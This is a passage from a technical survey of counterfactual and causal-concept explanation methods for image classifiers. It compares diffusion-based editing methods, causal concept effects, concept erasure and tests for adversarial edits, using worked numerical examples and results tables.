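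Step 4 is slow because it takes 59 denoising steps the first time, 58 the next, and so on, for a total of 1,770, plus the 60 guided ones. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) presents a faster version, FastDiME. The diffusion model already predicts the noise in z_t, so FastDiME can solve the equation above for x in one step, though the estimate is less accurate.

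Jeanneret's group later developed ACE, a method that makes use of adversarial examples, which are otherwise a problem in making counterfactual images. ACE first attacks the classifier to get an adversarial example, then passes it through a diffusion model, which turns the attack's invisible pattern into a visible and realistic change.

### Confining the edit to one region

A counterfactual image can look realistic without making clear which change altered the classifier's label. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had edited until the classifier labelled it "bulbul", another bird. The edit altered the head and feathers, the texture of the branch, and even the copyright caption, and any of these changes could have caused the new label.

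The RCSB method changes only the pixels inside a region R. A user can draw R by hand. Otherwise, the method computes an attribution map with Integrated Gradients, sums its values within small square cells, and selects the cells with the highest totals until they cover a set share of the image. A model related to diffusion models, trained to fill in missing regions, then uses the classifier's gradient as a guide to redraw R. For the jay, an edit to the head alone and another to the body alone each changed the label to "bulbul".

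Sobieski and colleagues say that one can then be certain which part the new prediction is based on. That is true of the region, but not of which property in it matters, because the redrawn feathers may differ in both colour and pattern.

*MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lets the editable region change during denoising. At every step it recomputes the classifier's gradient and allows changes only in the pixels where the gradient is largest, the top 5% for smiles and the top 10% for most other tasks. It also uses the one-step estimate of the clean image. It runs more than 30 times faster than DiME and 2.5 times faster than FastDiME.

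The next table uses figures collected for two tasks. One changes whether a face is smiling, and the other turns zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) or sorrels into zebras. The flip rate is the share of images whose label changed to the target. FID measures image quality, and lower is better.

| Method | Flip rate, smile | FID, smile | Flip rate, zebra and sorrel | FID, zebra and sorrel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
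| DiME | 97.2% | 3.17 | 0% | 222.9 |
| FastDiME | 99.0% | 4.18 | 14.0% | 96.5 |
| ACE | 97.6% | 1.27 | 47.0% | 84.5 |
| RCSB | 99.8% | 2.98 | 94.7% | 8.0 |
| MaskDiME | 100% | 0.71 | 99.7% | 32.5 |

All five methods work on smiles, but the older ones mostly fail on zebras. Evidently, a method that succeeds on the small, aligned pictures of faces used in much of this research may still fail on other photographs. RCSB produces more realistic horses, while MaskDiME changes the label more often. With settings that opened a larger region to editing, RCSB reached 99.7% too, but its FID rose to 13.0.

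### Stopping as soon as the label changes

CounterFlow, by Sevellec and colleagues, learns a flow without using noise. A flow is a rule that gives a direction of change for any image on the way from one class to another. During training, the method pairs each image with the most similar one from a batch of the target class, mixes the two, and learns to predict the direction from the first to the second. Training adds a penalty if the classifier doesn't assign the target label after a small step in that direction. To explain a new image, the method follows the predicted directions for 40 steps.

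On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, CounterFlow changed the label every time, while FastDiME changed it 16% of the time. CounterFlow's FID relative to real images of the target class was 62.54, compared with 115.04 for C3LT. The only other test was on handwritten digits, so how well CounterFlow works on photographs of ordinary size is still unknown.

Sevellec and colleagues also recorded the classifier's label as the image changed. In most of their examples the label changed early, and the later steps only made the new object more convincing. If the classifier already labels a frog a "ship" a quarter of the way through, most of the visible difference between the frog and the final ship played no part in changing the label. The final image meets the plausibility condition but does worse on proximity.

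*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stops earlier. It holds the noise at one level, revises the image up to 15 times, and returns the first version that the classifier assigns to the target label with a probability of at least 0.85. It runs about three times faster than MaskDiME, and on the smile task it changed every label with an FID of 0.69. On a sharper set of faces, turning early stopping off shifted the classifier's output slightly further, but it also raised FID from 1.98 to 3.47 and changed more unrelated facial attributes.

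### What the usual measures leave out

The flip rate measures validity and nothing else. An adversarial attack that always succeeds has a flip rate of 100%.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures realism. It passes two sets of images through a recognition network, summarises each set by the averages and correlations of the network's responses, and computes the distance between the summaries. The score therefore describes a set of images, not a single one. It also favours methods that change little of each image. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that large unmodified areas can bias it, since those areas are still parts of real photographs. A stricter version compares edited images from one half of the dataset with the images in the other half. On the smile task, this raises MaskDiME's FID from 0.71 to 3.29.

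Small edits also score well on measures of distance. The invisible edit of the 10,000-pixel picture would do very well on flip rate and distance, and probably on FID if the edited images are compared with the original photographs. Comparing the edits with real images of the target class, as Sevellec and colleagues do, should expose it, because the edited fire engines would still look like fire engines.

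For faces, researchers use a recognition network to test whether the edited image still shows the same person. The best methods now score 100%, so this test no longer separates them. Researchers also use another network to count how many facial attributes changed, and usually treat fewer as better. For smile edits, the average is 3.72 with DiME, 2.24 with RCSB and 1.71 with FiRe.

Jeanneret and colleagues argue that this count gives a false sense of security, because attributes occur together in the data. Suppose that smiling people in the training images wear make-up more often, and that the classifier has learned to use make-up as a sign of smiling. A counterfactual image that adds make-up reveals this, but it scores worse on the count because it changes an extra attribute. An edit that looks cleaner may therefore have left out something that the classifier uses. They also propose Correlation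 Difference, which measures whether attributes change together in the edits as they do in the data. Lower is better, and the confined edits do worse on smiles, with MaskDiME scoring 2.41 and RCSB 2.78, against 2.30 for DiME.

No measure in this group tests whether the visible difference is what changed the score. That would require a known correct answer, which counterfactual explanations generally lack, as Guo and colleagues point out.

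### What an altered picture adds to a map

Anyone who asks for a counterfactual image has to choose the other label, called the contrast class. The explanation can change with that choice, as it did for the suit and the bow tie.

A counterfactual image also shows in which direction a feature must change to alter the label. The two invented classifiers for "old", 0.2 + 0.6w and 0.8 − 0.6w, have the same occlusion map when the whiteness of the hair, w, is 0.5. Suppose the label changes to "young" when the score falls to 0.4. The counterfactual image then has darker hair for the first classifier, with w = 1/3, and whiter hair for the second, with w = 2/3.

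Finally, a counterfactual can change the whole image instead of one region. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "day" if its average brightness is above 0.6, and every pixel in one photograph has a brightness of 0.8. The nearest counterfactual by straight-line distance darkens every pixel by 0.2. This edit is visible, so the nearest counterfactual isn't always an adversarial example. It also shows that the classifier responds to brightness across the whole image.

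An edit confined to a tenth of the picture can't show this. Even turning that tenth black would lower the average brightness only to 0.72, and the label would still be "day". Similarly, Sevellec and colleagues left MaskDiME out of their comparison because the change in their tests might have to affect the whole image.

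## Measuring the effect of a named concept

A search for a counterfactual image may never change the fire engine's red paint. Someone who wants to know how the paint affects the model's score has to change only the paint in the photograph and compare the scores before and after.

Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, distinguish a search from an intervention by the order of steps. A search first finds an image that gets a different output and then examines which properties changed, while an intervention picks the property first. They warn that a search can bring in changes that merely accompany the real cause. Suppose a search turns the fire engine into a white vehicle without a ladder, and the classifier labels it "ambulance". The picture doesn't show how much each change contributed. Repainting alone might lower the "fire engine" score in this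 photograph by only 0.07, from 0.92 to 0.85. An intervention can also show that a property has no effect, whereas a successful search always returns some change.

Parafita and Vitrià knew of no image generator good enough for the task, so they tested the idea on 480,000 computer-drawn scenes that contain every combination of six properties, such as floor colour and object shape. This let them look up the altered version of any scene instead of generating it. For one scene that a classifier had mislabelled, they tried every value of each property, one property at a time, and found that only changing the floor colour corrected the label.

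### The causal concept effect

Goyal and colleagues turn this kind of test into a single number for a whole set of images. The causal concept effect of a concept C on a classifier f is

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)],

the average score when someone sets the concept to present, minus the average score when someone sets it to absent. Statisticians call the same quantity an average treatment effect when they compare patients who receive a drug with patients who don't.

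Suppose a classifier's score for "fire engine" is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the vehicle is red, plus 0.3 if it has a ladder. The causal concept effect of red is exactly 0.5. Now suppose that 90% of the red vehicles in a collection have ladders, against 10% of the others. Comparing the existing photographs of red vehicles with the rest gives

0.5 + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.74.

The extra 0.24 comes from the ladders. This is the same confounding as with the bicycles and cars, except that here the concept does have an effect and the observational estimate of it is too large.

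The effect also depends on how the images are produced. Goyal and colleagues point out that "setting a car to present" could mean pasting one fixed cut-out of a car into street scenes, or the far more complicated process by which cars end up in real photographs. The same classifier may respond differently to the two. "Absent" is equally ambiguous, because a vehicle that isn't red must have some other colour, so the experimenter still has to choose a replacement value, as with occlusion.

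### Coloured bars

To test the measure, Goyal and colleagues needed images in which they could change a concept exactly, so they drew pictures of a single bar, either horizontal or vertical, in red or green. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones and used colour as the concept. They varied how strongly colour correlated with class in the training data. In the 60/40 version, for instance, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. They could find the true effect of colour by changing the colour of each test bar and running the network again.

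| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Generated pairs | Edited images | Difference by observation | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first row the network ignores colour, but the two correlational measures still give colour some importance. The observed difference of 0.21 comes from the data and would be about the same whatever the network used. If the classes are the same size, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so any classifier that is always right will show a difference of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

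TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) finds a direction in the network's internal representation that separates images with the concept from images without it. It then reports the share of a class's images whose score would rise with a small step in that direction. Its 0.76 is therefore a share of images, not a change in score, so it isn't on the same scale as the true effect. A tiny rise on every image would give the maximum of 1.

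A network may not use a correlation in its training data. Goyal and colleagues found that, in a 90/10 version of the data, the network did not use colour when trained on enough examples, although TCAV gave colour a score of 1.0. Among the versions they tested, the network relied on colour only where at least one class was almost always the same colour, and even at 99/1 the effect was 0.58 rather than 1.

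### Generated pairs and edited images

For most photographs, nobody can write a program that repaints the concept, so Goyal and colleagues also tried two estimates based on a variational autoencoder. They trained it on the classifier's training data, and it generates an image from a latent code, a class label and a value for the concept.

Generated pairs come from random codes, each decoded once with the concept present and once with it absent. Comparing the classifier's scores within these pairs estimates the concept's effect on the classifier in general. An edited image comes from a real photograph, whose code is inferred and then decoded with the concept reversed. Comparing the scores for the edited image and the original can also help explain the classifier's score for that particular photograph. For example, removing the glasses from a photograph of a person lowered one classifier's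 score for "woman" from 0.88 to 0.40. In that classifier's training data, 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses.

On the bars, generated pairs came close to the true effect, but edited images gave only about half of it at 99/1. Goyal and colleagues ran the same comparison on two kinds of photograph. For the first, they pasted a cut-out object at a fixed place in pictures of bathrooms and showers, two scenes that classifiers easily confuse. When the scenes were easier to tell apart, the classifier learned to ignore the object. For the second, a network classified celebrities' faces as male or female, and the concept was blonde hair.

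| Data, with a 99/1 link | Reference value | Generated pairs | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Objects in scenes | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |
| Blonde hair | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 |

The scenes show the same shortfall as the bars, but the faces don't. However, the reference value for the faces is an estimate from edited images rather than the true effect. Nobody controlled how those photographs came about, so Goyal and colleagues used StarGAN, a GAN that changes attributes of faces, to recolour the hair in the test photographs. If editing an existing photograph tends to understate an effect, the reference and the estimate compared with it could both be too low and still agree.

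Better evidence that the shortfall is avoidable comes from coloured handwritten digits, where the true effect was known. With the strongest link between colour and digit, the true effect was 0.094, generated pairs gave 0.097 and edited images gave 0.099. (The numbers are small because they are averages over ten classes.)

Goyal and colleagues don't explain why the edits fall short on bars and scenes. One possibility is that the inferred code retains some of the original colour, so reversing the concept only partly repaints the bar. A fixed multiplier couldn't correct for the shortfall, because at 99/50 editing reduced the estimate for the bars from 0.39 to 0.04, but for the scenes only from 0.328 to 0.291.

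They suggest two checks for when a concept's true effect is unknown. The first treats the label itself as the concept, which ought to have a large effect. On the digits, the estimated effect was 0.152, and they expected a value close to the upper limit of 0.2. The second adds a dummy concept unrelated to the images, which ought to have no effect. Its estimated effect was 0.003. An estimate that fails either check is probably wrong, but one that passes both may still be wrong. For example, neither check would reveal an autoencoder that changes two correlated concepts together.

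### When one concept can't change alone

The definition assumes that someone can change one concept and leave all the others as they were. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail when concepts exclude one another. Black hair that becomes blonde is no longer black, so the effect of "blonde" is a comparison between blonde and the previous colour. For concepts with several values, they therefore define the effect between two named values, such as blonde and black, or average over the alternatives.

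Concepts that cause one another are more difficult. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, handle them with a structural causal model, which consists of a graph of which attributes influence which, and an equation for each attribute. In their graph for faces, being young influences grey hair, eyeglasses and a receding hairline. To make a given face older, their method

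1. infers a code for everything in the photograph that the attributes don't describe,
2. sets "young" to absent,
3. updates the hair, glasses and hairline by their equations, and
4. generates the new face from the code and the updated attributes.

Whether the hair should follow the age depends on what the investigator wants to know. Suppose a classifier's score for "retired" is 0.2, plus 0.5 for grey hair, plus 0.1 for wrinkles, and that 70% of old people have grey hair, against 10% of young people. Ageing a face always adds wrinkles. If the hair keeps its colour, the effect of age is 0.1. If the hair follows the causal model, the effect is

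0.1 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.4.

Both numbers are correct. The larger one is more relevant to whether the classifier treats old people differently, since old people tend to have grey hair. The smaller one, together with a separate effect of 0.5 for grey hair, better describes what the classifier responds to. But if an investigator held the wrinkles fixed as well, there would be nothing left to change, because age appears in an image only through its visible signs. The effect would then be zero for any classifier.

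When Parafita and Vitrià changed one feature of a scene, they also let the features that depended on it change. In their scenes, brightness depended on the colours of the floor and the wall, so changing the floor colour could also change the brightness. Changing the brightness alone didn't correct the label, which suggests that the floor colour mattered beyond its effect on brightness.

Dash and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that labels celebrities' faces "attractive" or not. They measured bias as the share of images that an edit moved into "attractive" minus the share that it moved out. Making the hair brown gave a bias of 0.041, which they treat as negligible, but making the hair brown and the skin pale gave 0.164. This combined edit changed the label of 18.6% of the images, and 94% of those changes were to "attractive". Mirroring the image gave −0.009. They compared each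 edited face with a reconstruction of the original from the same code, rather than with the original itself, so flaws in the reconstruction should affect both images. The "edited images" estimate of Goyal and colleagues lacks this safeguard.

All of this requires knowing the causal graph. The equations can come from data, but Dash and colleagues assume the graph, which they name as one of the method's two main limitations. They didn't analyse "male", because a graph of what follows from being male would have to include social conventions. A mistake in the graph also produces a mistake in the explanation, no matter how many times the classifier is tested. For example, if the graph wrongly had age influencing skin tone, the measured effect of age would include the classifier's response to skin tone.

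### Effects that cancel

The causal concept effect is an average, so it can be zero for a concept that matters in every image. Suppose glasses raise a classifier's score from 0.3 to 0.7 on half of all faces and lower it from 0.7 to 0.3 on the other half. The effect is then 0, even though adding or removing glasses changes the label of every face.

Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, use two probabilities that would reveal this:

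- The probability of necessity is the chance that a positive label becomes negative when the concept goes, among images that have both the concept and the positive label.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a negative label becomes positive when the concept appears, among images that have neither.

In the example with glasses, both are 1. They are properties of a concept across many images, unlike the necessary and sufficient sets of pixels in a single image.

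Alipour and colleagues computed these probabilities for another classifier of attractive faces, using 200 faces from a GAN. Adding heavy make-up or making a face look younger was most often sufficient to change "unattractive" to "attractive", and adding baldness or a moustache most often changed "attractive" to "unattractive". They treated the six attributes as independent, but their edits often changed other attributes too. They acknowledge that the method doesn't separate the attributes' effects well, so the figure for make-up may include some of the effect of looking younger or more feminine.

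### Changing a property by degrees

Comparing only "present" with "absent" can also miss changes in between. In the 2026 conference paper *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler imagine a young person whose hair gradually turns from brown to grey to white. A classifier may predict a higher age as the hair turns grey, then a lower age once it is white, because some young people bleach their hair. If the score for "old" goes from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and back to 0.2, the difference between the first and last images is zero.

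They extend the causal concept effect to such cases, and apply it to one image at a time. A text-guided image editor carries out an instruction such as darkening an animal's fur, with a setting that controls how strongly it follows the instruction. They raise this setting in equal steps, record the classifier's score at each step, and average the size of the slope:

(1 / number of steps) × the sum of |slope of the score at each step|.

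In the hair example, the score changes by 0.3 at every step, so the result is 0.3. Random fluctuation would also produce a positive value, so a permutation test shuffles the order of the scores 10,000 times and checks whether the real order gives an unusual result. The formula ignores the sign of the slope, so one has to look at the curve to see whether darker fur raises or lowers the score.

Penzel and Denzler trained one cat-and-dog classifier on ordinary photographs, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. When they gradually darkened the fur of a light dog, both biased classifiers changed their label and the unbiased one didn't. But the property gradients were almost the same, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, so a large gradient on a single image isn't a sign of bias. The difference was clearer when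 the gradients were averaged over all the dark cats in the test set, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

They also tested how well property gradients, occlusion and five other attribution methods predicted whether an edit would change the classifier's label. Since an attribution map doesn't predict this directly, they measured how much each map changed between the original and the edited image. For the two biased classifiers, property gradients were right 84% and 82% of the time, and occlusion 68% and 67%. For the unbiased classifier, property gradients were right 86% of the time and occlusion 85%.

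This comparison heavily favours property gradients. They are calculated from the classifier's scores during the same edit whose outcome they are supposed to predict, whereas occlusion maps were never meant for this task. Still, the result shows that a change in the map is a poor guide to whether a property has changed the label. Penzel and Denzler describe their method as a complement to attribution maps.

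A gradual change can also be made without a generator. Collections of skin photographs often show colourful patches stuck on the skin next to harmless moles. Penzel and Denzler blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, from transparent to opaque. A network whose training data had patches beside half of the harmless moles switched its label from melanoma to harmless. Its gradient was 0.00531, compared with 0.00061 for the same type of network trained without patches. In another experiment, they photographed toy animals on a turntable and found that the image-and-text model CLIP matched each toy to its name best when the toy stood sideways. Because the toys were really rotated, there was no image edit that could have changed something else.

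All of these methods can test only properties that someone has thought of. In *Explaining in Style*, a search finds the properties first, and a person then names them. This can uncover a property nobody suspected, but the name is a guess, and two properties that the generator always changes together would look like one. Penzel and Denzler suggest combining their method with ones that discover concepts. Researchers could then treat a discovered property as a hypothesis and test it by editing the named property separately.

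### Edits that a generator refuses

To separate two correlated concepts, an investigator needs images that contain one without the other, but these are the rarest in a generator's training data. Parafita and Vitrià anticipated in 2019 that a generator trained to produce realistic faces might fail to give a woman a moustache, or might remove other features that it associates with women to make the moustache fit.

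In July 2026, Oueslati and colleagues reported C-VCE, a method that builds a concept bottleneck into a diffusion model. The bottleneck is a layer that estimates named concepts, such as "smiling" or "beard", and passes the estimates to the rest of the network. A user can overwrite an estimate, for instance by switching "smiling" on, and the model redraws the image to match. C-VCE's smile edits succeeded 97.9% of the time, compared with 99.8% for an earlier diffusion method, L-DVCE, but changed the pixels about 31% less on average.

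The next test was to add beards to women, although the training data had hardly any examples of bearded women. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases, though with visible flaws, and C-VCE in 1.3%. When switching a face to "male" instead, C-VCE removed make-up but kept long hair, which some men in the data have.

The missing beards are a serious weakness for measuring an effect, though Oueslati and colleagues present them as a strength because the images stay plausible. Suppose a classifier adds 0.3 to its score for any face with a beard. If 1.3% of the edits on women succeed and the rest leave the score unchanged, the estimated effect is 0.013 × 0.3, or about 0.004, and an investigator would conclude that beards don't matter for women. The estimated effect of "male" would also include the effect of removing make-up. Forcing the edit, as L-DVCE does, doesn't fully solve the problem, because the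 classifier may respond to the resulting flaws in the image. At a minimum, an investigator should report how often the edit produced the concept and compute the effect only from images where it did.

### Erasing concepts inside the network

Another approach removes the concept from the network's internal representation instead of generating images. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (May 2026), Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues divide a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a head, which turns that list into a label. They treat each concept as a direction in the space of these lists, and they can find that direction without anyone labelling images with concepts. For "harbour", they give CLIP sentences about harbours, average the results, and use a fitted linear map to translate between CLIP's representation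 and the classifier's.

Erasing a concept means changing the list of numbers until it has no component in that concept's direction. This can also change the strength of other concepts whose directions overlap with it. Suppose "red" is the direction (1, 0), "vehicle" is (0.6, 0.8), and the image is at (1, 1). Multiplying matching numbers and adding the results gives a strength of 1 for "red" and 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 for "vehicle". Setting the image's first number to zero erases "red" but also reduces "vehicle" to 0.8. Canizales and colleagues tested three erasure methods, including one of their own that aims to hold the other strengths constant. In this example, it would move the image to (0, 1.75), where "red" is 0 and "vehicle" is still 1.4. But the second number rises from 1 to 1.75, which may be unlike anything the encoder produces from a real photograph. The researchers acknowledge that erasure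 can in practice alter the concepts it is meant to leave alone.

Another method is a search for minimal sufficient and necessary sets like those of Kelly and Chockler, but with sets of concepts, drawn from a vocabulary of 150 to 300, instead of pixels. "Harbour" was sufficient by itself for some photographs of ships, and "forest" for some photographs of deer, which suggests that the classifier relied on the surroundings.

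For correctly labelled photographs of cars, one combination of methods found an average of about 550 sufficient sets and 1,600 necessary sets per image. Most sets apply to only a few images, but in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer were enough to cover every image.

Some of the most common sets are strange. "Fairy" and "coal" were each among the top explanations for satellite pictures of cropland, and one explanation for ships combined "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". These might be real quirks of the classifier, or the direction labelled "sausage" might stand for something else. Canizales and colleagues found the fewest plausible explanations for VGG networks, and suspect that the linear map to CLIP, rather than the network's own logic, may be responsible.

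Covert and colleagues describe every removal-based explanation by how it removes parts, which model output it observes, and how it summarises the results. This method fits that description, since it sets a concept's strength to zero, observes the label, and summarises the results as minimal sets. The division between occlusion and counterfactual images is therefore partly a matter of terminology. Removing concepts such as "red" and "round" instead of regions of the image can separate a ball's colour from its shape, provided that the concept units are accurate.

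Removing a concept raises the same difficulties as removing part of an image, because zero strength is also a replacement value. Canizales and colleagues first subtract the average from all representations, so zero corresponds roughly to the average image, much as filling a region with the average colour does. A concept can also have a negative strength. Setting it to zero then raises it, which can deliberately add evidence in a way that a grey patch can't. One set for ships consisted of "bay" and a negative "countryside", so the label changed when the bay was removed and the countryside rose to an average level.

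To make the search feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the head's prediction away from the original label, so each check needs only one run. They report evidence for this in their own classifiers. The same assumption is false for pixels, as shown by the ladybird photograph whose predicted label changed to newt.

An edited photograph is easier to check than an erased representation. Penzel and Denzler point out that users can look at an edited image and see whether the edit changed the right property. An erased representation is a list of several hundred numbers, so users can't tell by looking at it whether "red" has gone and "vehicle" has stayed.

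## What a counterfactual image leaves uncertain

Anyone can see how a counterfactual image differs from the original, but the image doesn't show whether the classifier or the generator is responsible for a difference, which other edits would also have changed the label, or how much each change contributed. Researchers have proposed remedies, though several introduce a new uncertainty.

### Whose knowledge the picture shows

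Suppose a generator edits a brain scan until a classifier labels it "tumor", and the new scan shows a bright mass with a dark rim. The classifier may respond only to the brightness, and the generator may have added the rim because tumors in its training data usually have one. Kelly and colleagues name three possible sources of a visible change: the classifier's decision boundary, the generator's tendencies, and flaws in the search. The scan alone doesn't show which one produced the rim.

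Their own method, from September 2026, has no generator. It starts with a reference set of images that the classifier labels as diseased. For each of these, ReX computes in advance a set of pixels that is enough for the label. To explain an image labelled healthy, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Find the diseased image closest to it by straight-line distance.
2. List the distinct pixel values in that image's ReX explanation, in order of size.
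3. Mark a small rectangle on the healthy image, either where the other image's explanation is centred or where a clinician chooses.
4. Move each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, and run the classifier.
5. If the label stays the same, move further along the list until the image reaches a set distance from the original. Then try a larger rectangle.
6. When the label changes, smooth the edges of the edited patch.

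Kelly and colleagues tested this on one classifier of brain scans and one of skin lesions. They used all 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labelled negative, correctly or not. An edit counted as successful only if it changed the label and stayed within a set distance of the original. With ReX's complete explanations, the method succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within a perceptual distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48.

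A GAN and a diffusion model also changed most labels, but with much larger edits. On the skin images, they did better once larger distances were allowed. On the brain scans, every scan the GAN edited was further from its original, by pixel distance, than 99% of pairs of scans in the dataset are from each other. The GAN's edited scans also closely resembled one another, which suggests that it had learned to turn any scan into roughly the same diseased one.

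Kelly and colleagues deliberately gave up realism because they consider it unnecessary for an audit, and they measured only label changes and distances. Step 2 keeps the brightness values of a tumour but discards their arrangement. A changed label therefore shows that those values were enough to change it in that place, but not how the classifier responds to a tumour's shape. The procedure also doesn't check whether the edited patch works as an adversarial example. A kind of tumour that is missing from the reference set can't contribute any values. The reference values are still an outside influence on the explanation, but an auditor can inspect a list of pixel values far more easily than a generator.

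Another way to avoid the image generator's biases is to edit a numerical representation of the image instead of generating a new picture. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) presents DeX, which does this but leaves the viewer with no edited picture to check.

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, keep a generator but use the classifier to decide where the edit should go. The last layer of a typical classifier separates two labels with a flat boundary in its internal representation. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves an image's representation z straight towards that boundary:

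z(k) = z − 2k × (signed distance to the boundary) × (direction perpendicular to the boundary).

At k = 0.5 the representation is on the boundary. At k = 1 it is the original's reflection across the boundary, and the probabilities of the two labels have swapped. A generator turns each point along the way into a picture, so a user can watch the change happen gradually.

The goal of the edit depends on the classifier, but the picture's appearance depends only partly on it. For larger images, the classifier's representation contained too little fine detail and the first pictures came out blurred or artificial, so Chowdhury and colleagues had to pass detail from the classifier's earlier layers to the generator. Many pictures are compatible with the same point in the classifier's final representation, so the remaining detail has to come from somewhere other than the last layer.

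### Counterfactuals made without the classifier

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, August 2026) proposes the opposite approach, making counterfactual images without using the classifier. He and Gori see classifier guidance as a weakness because it can steer an edit towards shortcuts.

The method learns from two collections of images, such as scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each scan into a code w for a GAN, and a second network splits w into a common part c and a class-specific part s, so that c + s is close to w. During training, one network learns to predict from c which collection a scan came from, another learns to predict s from c, and the splitting network learns to make both predictions fail. To produce a counterfactual, the method keeps c and replaces s with the class-specific part of a scan from the other collection.

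He and Gori then tested the edited scans on a separately trained classifier. Adding a tumour changed the classifier's label to the target 95.3% of the time, and removing one did so 91.4% of the time. DiME, which uses the classifier to guide its edits, reached 94.7% for adding and 74.1% for removing. The split wasn't perfect, because a simple classifier could still identify the collection from c 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

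These images mainly show how the two collections differ. If every scan with a tumour also has a hospital's marker in the corner, swapping the class-specific part would add both. A classifier that relies only on the tumour and one that relies only on the marker would both change their labels, so the same image would be given as the explanation for both. A doctor who wants to know what a disease looks like may prefer an edit that isn't steered towards a classifier's shortcuts, but an auditor needs to see those shortcuts.

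One advantage of the method for testing a classifier is that the edit isn't tuned to that classifier's weaknesses, so a changed label is less likely to be an adversarial effect. The edit is best understood as an intervention on several properties at once. He and Gori acknowledge that their factors are not identifiable without strong assumptions, which means that different ways of splitting the code could fit the data equally well. They add that the method can't discover causes.

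### Adversarial edits among realistic images

The plausibility condition is meant to exclude adversarial examples, but researchers disagree about how these differ from counterfactual images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that the two are formally equivalent and differ only in what the change means. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, proposes two formal differences. An adversarial example must be misclassified, which a counterfactual need not be, and the two differ in how close they have to be to the original. By the first criterion, the face relabelled "smiling" because of a more opaque watermark resembles an adversarial example, since the person still isn't smiling. Yet the change is visible and shows what the classifier responds to.

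Bender, Herrmann and colleagues point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) that adversarial edits also exist among realistic images. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "blond" score of 0.9 and changes the label when the score falls below 0.5. Darkening the hair lowers the score steadily, and the label changes once the hair is light brown. Making the background slightly warmer lowers the score to 0.45, but only at one shade. With a little more or less warmth, the score returns to 0.9. Both edited photographs look real, but the one with the warmer background is closer to the original. A search for the nearest realistic counterfactual would choose it, although it reveals only a quirk of the classifier.

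Bender and colleagues therefore judge counterfactuals by three criteria from a 1993 work on explaining expert systems. Fidelity means that the edit is plausible and follows the main ways in which the classifier's score varies. Understandability means that few properties change. Sufficiency means that the explanation contains enough different counterfactuals to act on. Their algorithm, SCE (smooth counterfactual explorer), is designed to meet all three:

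1. Train a second network, the surrogate, to reproduce the classifier's scores. Its training includes blended images, adversarial images and softened labels, so that its score varies more smoothly.
2. Edit the photograph in small steps, using the surrogate's gradient and a diffusion model that keeps the image realistic.
3. After each step, restore the original pixels in some regions, so that the edit stays confined.
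4. Stop when the original classifier changes its label.
5. Search again, but block the changes that the previous counterfactual made.

One test of SCE used synthetic pictures of a grey square on a plain background, with the brightness of the two correlated. The classifier had learned to rely mainly on the background. SCE changed the classifier's label for every picture. Without the surrogate, it changed the label for only 2% of them. Without the diffusion model, it changed the label for 48.5%, but many of those edits were adversarial by the study's own measure.

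SCE's edits usually changed the background, as they should. DiME scored zero on the measure of how often an edit changed the dominant feature. But the measure may be unstable. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), DiME averaged 31.6% on a related measure over four runs, with a standard deviation of 31.7 percentage points.

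### What a smoothed classifier explains

SCE checks the final image with the original classifier, so every successful counterfactual shows a real change of label. However, the surrogate influences which counterfactual the search finds. If the original classifier relies partly on a fine texture that the surrogate ignores, nothing directs the search to change the texture, and the user won't learn that it matters. Leaving out such quirks may suit someone who wants to understand the classifier's general behaviour, but someone investigating how it could fail may be looking for them.

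*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) prioritizes faithfulness over realism. Its method, ECCCo, uses the classifier's own parameters to estimate which inputs are typical of a class, instead of training a separate generator. The counterfactuals are therefore plausible only to the extent that the classifier has learned plausible patterns. A strange-looking counterfactual may be evidence about the classifier, whereas SCE's diffusion model would tend to make it look normal.

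### Tests for adversarial edits

To detect adversarial edits, Bender and colleagues introduced the non-adversarial rate in their 2025 paper. They train a second copy of the classifier from a different random starting point and calculate

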